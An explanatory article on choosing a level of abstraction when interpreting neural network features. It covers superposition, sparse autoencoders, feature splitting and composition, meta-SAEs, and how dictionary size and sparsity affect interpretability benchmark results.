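# Choosing a level of abstraction when interpreting hierarchical features in neural networks

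## What feature hierarchies are and what there is to choose

A feature hierarchy orders the properties that a neural network represents internally, with some properties more general than others and some made by combining others. A language model may represent punctuation in general and the comma in particular. An image model may detect wheels and, later in the computation, cars. Such hierarchies matter in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Someone describing what a model represents at a point in a sentence often has several correct answers available ("punctuation", "a comma", "a comma in a list of names") and must choose one. Researchers call this choosing a level of abstraction. The phrase covers at least four different choices, which are easy to confuse.

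### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer contains many neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, which measures how strongly it responds to that input. The list of a layer's activations is a vector, and much of interpretability is working out what these vectors represent.

Researchers who study transformers, the design behind today's language models, often examine a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. The model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and every layer then takes its input from the sum so far and adds its output to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small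 models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works for some neurons but not others. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at a particular angle and to very little else. But they also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and could find no subtle property that these share. Language models have such neurons too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model in which a single neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. These neurons are called polysemantic, and they make a computation hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 connections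 between meanings.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and letting the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Two features, each either on (1) or off (0), share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Keeping only the positive part of $h$ recovers the first feature, and keeping only the negative part recovers the second. The scheme fails when both are on, because they cancel to zero. If each is on independently with probability $p$, this happens on a fraction $p^2$ of inputs, or one in ten thousand at $p = 0.01$. Superposition therefore causes few errors when features are sparse, meaning rarely on.

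Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two orthogonal features, each represented by its own neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features remain orthogonal and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemantic neurons can arise. Suppose a single on-off neuron helps predict the next token, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features each call for a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

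In the residual stream the case against reading single coordinates is stronger still. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate every matrix that touches the stream without changing the model's behaviour, so its axes have no special status. What remains is to look for directions, and to write the activation vector $x$ as a sum of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present on this input, and $b$ is a constant offset. Bricken and colleagues, who set the problem up this way, took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

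People seem to find directions easier to make sense of than neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports experiments in which 560 participants saw images that strongly activated a unit of an image classifier, then picked which of two new images belonged with them. They did better when the unit was a sparse direction than when it was a neuron, and the gap was larger in the deepest layers. The directions came from matrix factorisation, an older technique than the one most language-model work now uses, so the result favours directions in general over neurons but doesn't support any particular method of finding them.

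Finding a direction is fairly easy for a researcher who already knows what to look for. The researcher collects activations on labelled inputs ("this text is French", "this text is not") and trains a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the label. If the probe succeeds, the property is linearly readable from the activations, but the model may not use it. Shi and colleagues note that even randomly initialised networks make broad families of properties linearly readable. A probe can also do poorly on a property that the model does represent. In the two-features-in-one-number example, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. The labels also set the probe's grain (how finely it divides what the model represents), so a probe trained to detect punctuation doesn't show whether the model also distinguishes commas from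 semicolons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another model, at one chosen place, to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$, of length $n$, into a list $f(x)$ of length $m$:

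$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

A decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The function $\sigma$ keeps the entries of $f(x)$ from going negative and leaves most of them at exactly zero. In the original design, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $S$ is the sum of the entries. A later variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Some versions add a further term to reactivate entries that have stopped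 firing.

Each of the $m$ entries is called a latent, and $m$ is the dictionary size. The L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. The L0 of each SAE was between about 35 and 44, and the largest SAE uses about 44 of its 98,304 latents to describe a typical activation vector.

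A latent has an activation, the number $f_i(x)$ that the encoder computes, and a decoder direction, the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that it adds to the reconstruction whenever it is active. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or fire in exact proportion and have orthogonal directions. Anyone who matches latents across dictionaries, or calls one latent a finer version of another, therefore needs to say whether they are comparing activations or decoder directions.

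The encoder is deliberately weak, using one matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinearity, which is close to what a layer of the model could do. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the more powerful algorithms for this kind of decomposition, but they worried that a strong enough method would recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

From here on, "feature" means a property of the input that the model represents internally, and "latent" means a unit of a trained dictionary. The hope is that latents correspond to features, but whether a given latent does is an empirical question, and using one word for both assumes the answer. Suvorikova and colleagues make a similar distinction, as do Shi and colleagues, but usage varies. Olah and colleagues define a feature as any scalar function of the input. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*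 (2025) applies "feature" to the activation of a single SAE unit, and many papers switch between senses within a page.

This confusion leads to errors when people count features. One SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fired. Neither number is an estimate of how many features the model has. Researchers choose the dictionary size before training. Shi and colleagues also cite a warning from the Gemma Scope project, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that many latents probably overlap and that finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

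### Three relations that share a name

Papers call at least three different relations hierarchical.

The most common kind of feature hierarchy runs from general to specific. For example, punctuation is a parent and the comma is one of its children. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses the example of fruit, with apple, banana and pear as children. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats the relation as set inclusion, so the inputs that contain a comma are a subset of those that contain punctuation. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, use a looser definition, in which a child is a more specific property within the scope of its parent, so its presence typically implies the parent's. Under this definition, "tennis racket" can be a child of "tennis", although a racket is not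 a kind of tennis, and a child can have several parents. In an ideal dictionary, the parent latent would fire whenever a child latent does. In practice, a specific latent often fires in place of the general one on some inputs. This failure is called feature absorption.

The ordering also doesn't have to follow a human taxonomy. Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and found a parent latent for "pool" with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it. This grouping makes sense for a model that learned from captions, where the same word covers all three.

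The second relation is combination within a layer. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one per pairing, and describe the same input with one. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution even though colour and shape vary independently and the nine latents carry no information that the six lacked. (The merging of independent features into one latent is feature composition.)

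"Blue square" is a child of "blue" by set inclusion alone, just as "comma" is a child of "punctuation", which is why the two relations get confused. They differ in what remains when the parent is removed. Removing "blue" from "blue square" leaves "square", a separate feature that also occurs with red and green, while removing "punctuation" from "comma" leaves no obvious separate feature that also occurs outside punctuation. Many cases in real models will fall somewhere in between, and a test based only on which latents fire together cannot classify them.

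The third relation, and the oldest of the three in this literature, is assembly across layers. Image classifiers typically detect points and edges in early layers, then contours and textures, then objects and scenes (*Granular Concept Circuits*, 2025). In a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars. They could read from its weights that it is excited by window features in the upper part of its field of view and wheel features in the lower part. The next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a clean car detector. This was one of the observations behind the idea of superposition.

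A wheel feature and a car feature are linked because one helps compute the other, not because a wheel is a kind of car. Evidence for this causal link has to come from the network's weights or from interventions on the network. Co-occurrence is not enough, because wheels and roads also appear together, and that doesn't show how the network detects either.

### Four choices under one phrase

The level of abstraction of an interpretation can mean how fine-grained a dictionary is at one layer. Researchers control this mainly through dictionary size, and secondarily through sparsity. As a dictionary grows, several specific latents often replace one general latent, which is called feature splitting. Composition can happen at the same time, so a larger dictionary is not simply a finer one. The labels a researcher picks after training also affect how fine-grained the interpretation is. *The Building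 Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes several neurons in one image classifier that all detect floppy ears, but with slightly different droopiness, length and surroundings. Labeling them all "floppy ear" makes the description coarser than the network.

The choice of which layer to read is separate from the choice of grain, so one can't assume that early layers give fine features and late layers give abstract ones. Changing the dictionary size gives a different description of the same vectors, whereas another layer has different vectors to describe. Leask and colleagues varied the dictionary size, training eight dictionaries on a single layer of GPT-2 Small. The Gemma Scope project varied the layer, training SAEs at every layer of two of the Gemma 2 models.

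Depth doesn't correspond neatly to generality either. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit in which InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways, then merges them into a more general detector that ignores orientation. In the car example, the later feature is more complex, which is different from being more general. A single layer can also hold features of several degrees of generality. One of the dictionaries that Grandien and colleagues trained on CLIP's output has latents for birds, for chickens, and for roosters, hens and eggs. In a transformer, the residual stream makes such mixing likely, because a simple feature that an early layer wrote can remain there many layers later. So a researcher who finds "comma" at some layer and wants "punctuation" can try a smaller dictionary at the same layer or a dictionary of the same size at another layer, but has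 no reason to expect the same answer from both.

Researchers also choose the size of the unit to explain. It can be one feature, a group of features treated as one thing, or a circuit, which Olah and colleagues define as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. They often studied circuits of fewer than a dozen features, though some are much larger. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that showing a person tens of thousands of individual neurons is useless, and that even the few hundred channels of a layer can be overwhelming (a channel is one detector applied at every position in the image). Grouping leaves fewer things to look at but loses information. Which information it loses depends on the purpose of the grouping, since the groups that best summarise what the network detected may not be the ones that best summarise what would change its output.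 The groups in that paper are also specific to one image, so each new image needs new groups.

The last choice comes from neuroscience. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend the three levels of analysis that David Marr proposed for the study of the brain:

- The computational level concerns what the system computes and what the computation is for. A cash register adds.
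- The algorithmic level (also called representational) concerns how the system represents the information and what steps it takes. The register might use decimal digits, adding the smallest first and carrying when a sum passes nine.
- The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as gears or silicon.

For a language model, the corresponding claims might be that it completes sentences grammatically, that it finds the subject and makes the verb agree with it in number, and that a particular set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

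Marr's levels differ in the kind of question they answer and have little to do with how detailed the answer is. A computational account can be much longer than an account of the hardware. Replacing a small dictionary with a large one therefore changes the account of how the model represents its input, but that account stays at the algorithmic level, and no dictionary size will make it explain what the computation is for. He et al. argue that a full understanding needs all three levels, which other researchers dispute.

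These choices affect one another, but none determines the others, and three questions recur in the research on them. How should an interpreter decide how fine-grained the features should be, given that a dictionary of any size will produce latents? What can an interpreter claim a single feature means when it has parents, children and parts in earlier layers? Could any single level be enough to understand a model completely?

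## What changes when a dictionary is made larger

Dictionary size is the easiest of these choices to experiment on. A researcher can train several sparse autoencoders on the same activations with different numbers of latents and compare the results. If a model has one correct list of features, then beyond some size, larger dictionaries should learn the same latents plus some that never fire, but researchers have not yet found such a size.

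### Splitting and missing concepts

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes on a language model with a single transformer layer. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text that looks like random letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters within base64 and one mostly on digits. The third made no sense until the researchers saw that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It was firing on base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text. The researchers had not been looking for that distinction, and a probe trained on the label "base64" would have missed it.

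At least some of these splits correspond to differences in the model's predictions. The letter latent and the digit latent favour nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to another digit. This is probably because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose favours generic words like "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning text favours "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra favours "quotient" and "subgroup".

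Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features". On this view, the model packs similar true features into tight clusters of directions, and a dictionary that is too small covers each cluster with one broader latent. The choice of size would then matter little, since a small dictionary would give a fair summary of what a large one gives in detail. They also observed that latents at one size could both split and merge to form the latents at the next, a pattern of refinement "more complex than a tree" that fits this view less well.

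The following year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, compared three much larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Latents split again, with one "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary becoming two in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had latents that did not come from splitting. A group of earthquake latents appeared in the 4 million and 34 million dictionaries, but nothing nearby in the 1 million dictionary seemed related. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not, so each increase in size added latents for rarer elements.

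Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods). They found that, as a rough rule, a concept has an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the text is slightly below one over the number of live latents. By that rule, a dictionary needs around a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but even in the 34-million-latent dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

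A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. So the borough count shows that the dictionary lacks dedicated latents for some concepts, but not whether it can represent them with combinations of other latents.

These results from 2023 and 2024 suggested that extra latents could refine old concepts or add new ones, but there was no systematic way to tell how much they did of each.

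### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues made that comparison in 2025 to test the idea of canonical units. A set of units is canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit in it breaks down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they used SAE stitching, in which they moved latents from one dictionary into another and measured how the reconstruction changed.

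A researcher can compare two SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536, by inserting a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller. Each reconstruction is a sum of the latents' contributions, so the researcher adds the new latent's contribution to the smaller SAE's sum. The larger SAE's encoder still determines when that latent fires. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent has supplied something the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had a similar latent, and much the same contribution is being added twice. They call the inserted latent a reconstruction latent in this case.

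Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" uses a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It compares the decoder direction of each latent in the larger SAE with the most similar one in the smaller SAE, and counts the latent as novel if the similarity is below 0.7. The 0.7 cutoff comes from looking at which latents helped and which hurt when inserted into the smaller SAE. The same method gave a cutoff of 0.4 for two public Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

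Inserting reconstruction latents requires removing the similar latents from the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose similarity passed the cutoff, and then swapped each connected cluster as a block. By adding the novel latents and swapping the clusters, they could move from the 768-latent SAE to the 12,288-latent one in four stages. Adding novel latents raises the number active at once and lowers the error. Swapping almost always lowers the number active, because the larger SAE represents the same content with fewer latents at a time. Its effect on the error is less clear. Leask and colleagues report that swaps reduce the error on average over the whole sequence, but an appendix reports that individual swaps generally increase it.

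Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smaller one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29. The larger SAE's error also rises on those inputs, but by half as much. The pattern is similar when averaged over all 657 latents.

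Retraining noise can't account for most of this, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. The exact count of 657 is less reliable, since it depends on a cutoff that had to drop to 0.4 for a different model. A new direction also need not represent a new concept. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) raises the possibility that extra latents tile one common, continuous feature ever more finely and never reach the rare ones. Still, the smaller dictionary was missing something, since inserting all the low-similarity latents into the 768-latent SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two SAEs.

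The full series of eight SAEs doesn't show a size at which this stops:

| Dictionary size | Latents active on average (L0) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Each doubling of the dictionary reduces the error by less than the one before, but the error never levels off, and no size stands out as the one at which the dictionary contains every feature.

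### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues argue that training a very large dictionary to fix the incompleteness of small ones creates a different problem. Some latents in their larger SAEs were each close to several latents in the smaller one. This merging, which Bricken and colleagues had also noticed, looked like feature composition.

The example of three colours and three shapes shows why training would favour latents for combinations. Suppose each colour and each shape has its own direction, all at right angles, and a blue square contributes 1 unit along "blue" and 1 unit along "square". A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, represents the blue square with two activations of 1, so a penalty on the sum of activations is 2. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, has a "blue square" direction halfway between the two and needs one activation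 of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, but the penalty is smaller with nine latents. If the penalty counts active latents instead, it is 2 for the six-latent dictionary and 1 for the nine-latent one.

Composition, which gives each pair of colour and shape its own latent, takes nine dictionary entries in this example, while separate latents for colours and shapes take six. With ten colours and ten shapes, the counts are 100 and 20, so only a large dictionary has room for composition. The example also assumes that blue and square always appear at full strength. If their strengths varied independently, blue squares would spread over a plane instead of lying along one line, and a single latent could no longer reconstruct them all.

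To look for composition in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents and trained a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents to reconstruct each latent's decoder direction from about four meta-latents. If the original latents were indivisible and unrelated, a dictionary less than a twentieth of the size should have reconstructed their directions poorly.

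Their best-known result is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. In an earlier post on this work, Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce and Patrick Leask, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, give the full decomposition, with the strength of each meta-latent:

- science and scientists (0.31)
- prominent figures (0.30)
- cosmic and astronomical terms (0.25)
- German names, places and words (0.21)
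- electricity and energy (0.20)
- words starting with a capital E (0.19)

A latent for rugby breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

The meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary small SAE. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an SAE of similar size, retrained the encoder, and lost only a little accuracy. So one can describe the latents of a large dictionary, at least roughly, using the latents of a small one.

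The meta-SAE explains only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained variance matters more here than it would for an ordinary SAE, because any indivisible part of a latent would be found there. If GPT-2 has a direction specific to Einstein, beyond those for science, fame and Germany, a dictionary of 2,304 shared meta-latents would not capture it, and it would end up in the error. The Einstein latent could then be a sum of general parts plus a specific part of its own, and "Einstein" could be a perfectly good feature.

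Leask and colleagues also tested whether the decompositions are interpretable. They gave a language model (GPT-4o-mini) descriptions of the meta-latents active on a latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of a random sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But the four wrong options described random latents, so the model only had to distinguish a latent for Einstein from one for something like a comma, which is easier than distinguishing it from one for another physicist. The same model had also written the meta-latent descriptions by summarising the latents each one is active on, including the latent being tested. The score shows that the decompositions are on topic, but it is weak evidence that they list the correct parts.

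Two directions can also be similar without one being part of the other. In the post, Bussmann and colleagues list the latents from the same large SAE that lie closest to Einstein. "Physics" comes first with a similarity of 0.50, followed by "astronomer" and Edison, both at 0.47, though Edison is not a component of Einstein. In an SAE with 3,072 latents, the sixth-closest latent to Einstein fires on Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations. Directions can be close because their concepts appear in similar contexts as well as because they share components, and a method that uses only decoder directions has trouble telling these cases apart. Bussmann and colleagues don't claim to have found the true atoms, and they say they would not be surprised if meta-latents are about as atomic as the latents of a normal SAE of the same width.

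Interventions are better evidence here. In GPT-2, swapping the whole Tokyo latent for the Paris latent replaces one city with the other. Bussmann and colleagues instead found a combination of meta-latents that changed Tokyo's language to French and its currency to the euro but kept it in Japan, as we would expect if the city latents combine separable attributes. They call this an informal case study. It covered three cities and didn't measure what else the edit damaged.

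All of the meta-SAE work used GPT-2 Small, and the stitching work added only Gemma 2 2B, so the size of these effects in frontier models is unknown. The mix of split and new latents in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that the pattern isn't limited to small models. *MetaSAEs* (2026) applies the diagnosis to training by training an ordinary SAE and a small meta-dictionary together, and penalising any latent that the meta-dictionary can easily reconstruct.

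### What splitting could mean

Suppose a small dictionary has a "punctuation" latent, and a larger one instead has "comma", "full stop" and "semicolon" latents. Researchers have drawn at least three different conclusions from observations like this.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the finest latents are the real features and that a "punctuation" latent merges several of them. If they are right, splitting should stop once the dictionary contains every real feature, and each split latent should have its own effect on the model's output. The base64 and "the" examples support the prediction about effects, but there is no evidence yet that splitting stops.

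Leask and colleagues lean towards the view that many split latents are composites. If so, their parts should recur in otherwise unrelated latents, and it should be possible to change each part separately, as with Tokyo's currency. Loosening the sparsity constraint should also reduce the splitting, because the constraint favours merging the parts. Their clearest example is a latent for the word "talk". In the dictionary of 24,576 latents, it has one meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the dictionary of 49,152, it has become seven latents, most of which combine that same meta-latent with others, such as "verbs used as nouns" or "verbs in the imperative". Bussmann and colleagues suspect that part of this result comes from the setup, because they trained this meta-SAE on eight dictionaries together, which gives more weight to directions that appear in several of them.

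Another possibility is that the model represents both the general property and the specific ones, and splitting occurs because the dictionary can't show both levels of this hierarchy at once. If so, a large enough dictionary should contain the parent and child features together. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports splitting in SAEs trained on document embeddings and groups the latents into "feature families" of related concepts. This fits the hierarchical explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

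The Einstein latent shows how hard it is to tell composites from hierarchy. A "blue square" latent combines colour and shape, which vary independently, but Einstein is always a scientist and always German-born. As Bussmann and colleagues explain, the sparsest solution is for the Einstein latent to include those properties, since they come with every mention of him. A meta-SAE would split the "blue square" latent into its independent parts and the Einstein latent into its parent features, and the two outputs would look alike. High similarity between the new latents, the usual sign of splitting, doesn't help either, because they would be similar whether they were neighbouring true features, shared a part, or shared a parent.

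Latents might also split because of the training objective rather than anything in the model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses that objective without assuming anything about how the data arise. Whenever a datapoint activates two latents with different directions, a single new latent pointing at that datapoint would fit it equally well with a smaller penalty. With enough latents available, splitting therefore continues until every direction in which data lie from the dictionary's constant offset has its own latent. For messy data, that means roughly one latent per datapoint. Dorrell also proves that an optimal dictionary of this kind can't contain a "labrador" latent that fires only when a "dog" latent does, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. The objective breaks up hierarchies even when the network has them, so the absence of parent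 latents from a dictionary isn't evidence that the model lacks parent features.

Shi and colleagues show that, on one toy distribution, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents scores better on combined error and sparsity than the best possible dictionary of two latents. The larger dictionary improves the score without recovering any features. They conclude that split latents need a causal test of whether the model treats them differently.

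Dorrell's result counts against the idea that an infinitely large dictionary would recover the true features, but it applies to an objective that penalizes the sum of activations, and it assumes an ideal encoder. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so if $k$ is large enough, a parent latent can stay active alongside its child without increasing the loss.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, used TopK SAEs and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of atomic features. They then prove that a dictionary of limited size and suitable sparsity recovers the most common atoms, and that larger dictionaries recover those and more. Their proof that the atoms are unique requires the features to occur in every combination and at varied strengths. The colour and shape example breaks both conditions (red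 and blue never occur together, and blue is always at full strength), so it isn't a counterexample. Which of the two better describes a real network is an empirical question.

One possible explanation for splitting is that the dictionary has too few latents to represent every feature separately. If a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat", a dictionary with one latent for all three learns a blend that fires on all pets. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn each atom separately, including the parent, "pet". Dictionaries would therefore lose the parent at intermediate sizes and recover it at larger ones.

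Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with SAEs from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match above 0.7 in every one of the five larger SAEs. They also saw the parent latent return in a larger SAE. At 512 latents, one latent fired on 88% to 100% of the inputs beginning with each of "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". At 2,048, the corresponding "a" latent fired on only 24% to 39% of the "ab", "ap" and "as" inputs, and each of those three groups had its own latent. At 131,072, an "a" latent fired on at least 93% of every group, and all four groups also had their own latents.

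This is the strongest evidence so far that larger dictionaries aren't just finer versions of smaller ones. It conflicts less with Leask and colleagues' result than it first appears to, because they counted how many latents in a larger dictionary are new, while Peng and colleagues counted how many latents in a smaller one survive. Seventy percent of 4,096 is under 3,000 latents, or about 2% of the largest dictionary, so a stable core of common features can coexist with a very long tail that changes with dictionary size.

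The return of the parent is also confounded, because Peng and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same $k$ as the largest, the dip disappeared. They take this to mean that an overly tight sparsity setting may be the main cause of splitting. If so, dictionary size and sparsity together determine how fine-grained the latents are, and two dictionaries of the same size can differ in whether they have a "punctuation" latent.

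They have not yet run the test on a residual stream, the source of most of the splitting in this literature, but they name it as the natural next step. They also did not find a dictionary size at which to stop on the embeddings. Average recovery of their labelled hierarchies was best at the two largest sizes they trained, at every level from general to specific.

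## Setting dictionary size and sparsity for a purpose

No dictionary size has turned out to be the natural place to stop, so an interpreter needs some other reason to pick one. The obvious reason is the job at hand, which might be detecting a property, steering the model's output, removing knowledge, tracing a mechanism or surveying what the model represents. The procedure takes four steps:

1. Name the purpose and choose a score that measures success at it.
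2. Train or download dictionaries of several sizes for the same layer of the same model.
3. Score all of them.
4. Report how the conclusion changes with size, as well as the result from the best dictionary.

The easiest step to skip is checking a result against dictionaries of other sizes. Suppose a researcher finds no latent for sarcasm and concludes that the model doesn't represent it. If three larger dictionaries also lack one, the conclusion is a little stronger. If the next size up has a sarcasm latent, its absence from the first dictionary was a result of the dictionary chosen, rather than evidence that the model doesn't represent sarcasm.

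### One set of dictionaries, several best sizes

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, propose a hierarchical SAE, and for comparison they also trained four ordinary ones on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The L0 of all four is close to 50, so the differences between them come mainly from dictionary size. Higher is better in every column:

| Dictionary size | Variance explained | RAVEL | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability | Absorption score |
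|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.613 | 0.539 | 0.863 | 0.813 | 0.988 |
| 4,096 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.879 | 0.829 | 0.974 |
| 8,192 | 0.684 | 0.627 | 0.862 | 0.854 | 0.901 |
| 16,384 | 0.712 | 0.661 | 0.855 | 0.861 | 0.844 |

The last four columns are tests from the standard suite for comparing SAEs, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SAEBench*:

- RAVEL tests editing. The experimenter copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still having Parisians speak French.
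- Sparse probing tests detection. A linear probe has to predict a label, such as a person's profession, from only a few latents (five in these results).
- Automated interpretability tests whether a latent is easy to describe. A language model writes a description from texts that activate the latent, then uses it to predict which new texts will.
- The absorption score tests whether a general latent covers all its cases, here words that start with a given letter. Luo and colleagues report one minus the absorbed fraction, so absorption itself grows from 1.2% to 15.6%.

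The largest of these dictionaries is the best choice for changing one fact about a city without disturbing the others, and the smallest is best when a single general latent needs to fire on every case. Dictionary size hardly matters for detecting a labelled property with five latents.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests five times on one unchanged SAE to work out how large a difference between two single runs must be to distinguish it from noise. The threshold was 0.004 for RAVEL and 0.012 for probing with five latents. The rise in RAVEL from the smallest dictionary to the largest is about thirty times its threshold, but the 0.008 fall in probing accuracy is below its threshold and could be noise.

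The probing peak at 4,096 latents is harder to judge. Its score is 0.016 higher than the score at 2,048, which just exceeds the minimum, but that minimum accounts only for noise from repeating the test. Retraining the SAE adds more noise. When Chanin trained four similar SAE designs from three random seeds each, only seven of 34 metrics clearly separated the designs. Luo and colleagues give only one score per size, so the peak isn't a good reason to choose 4,096.

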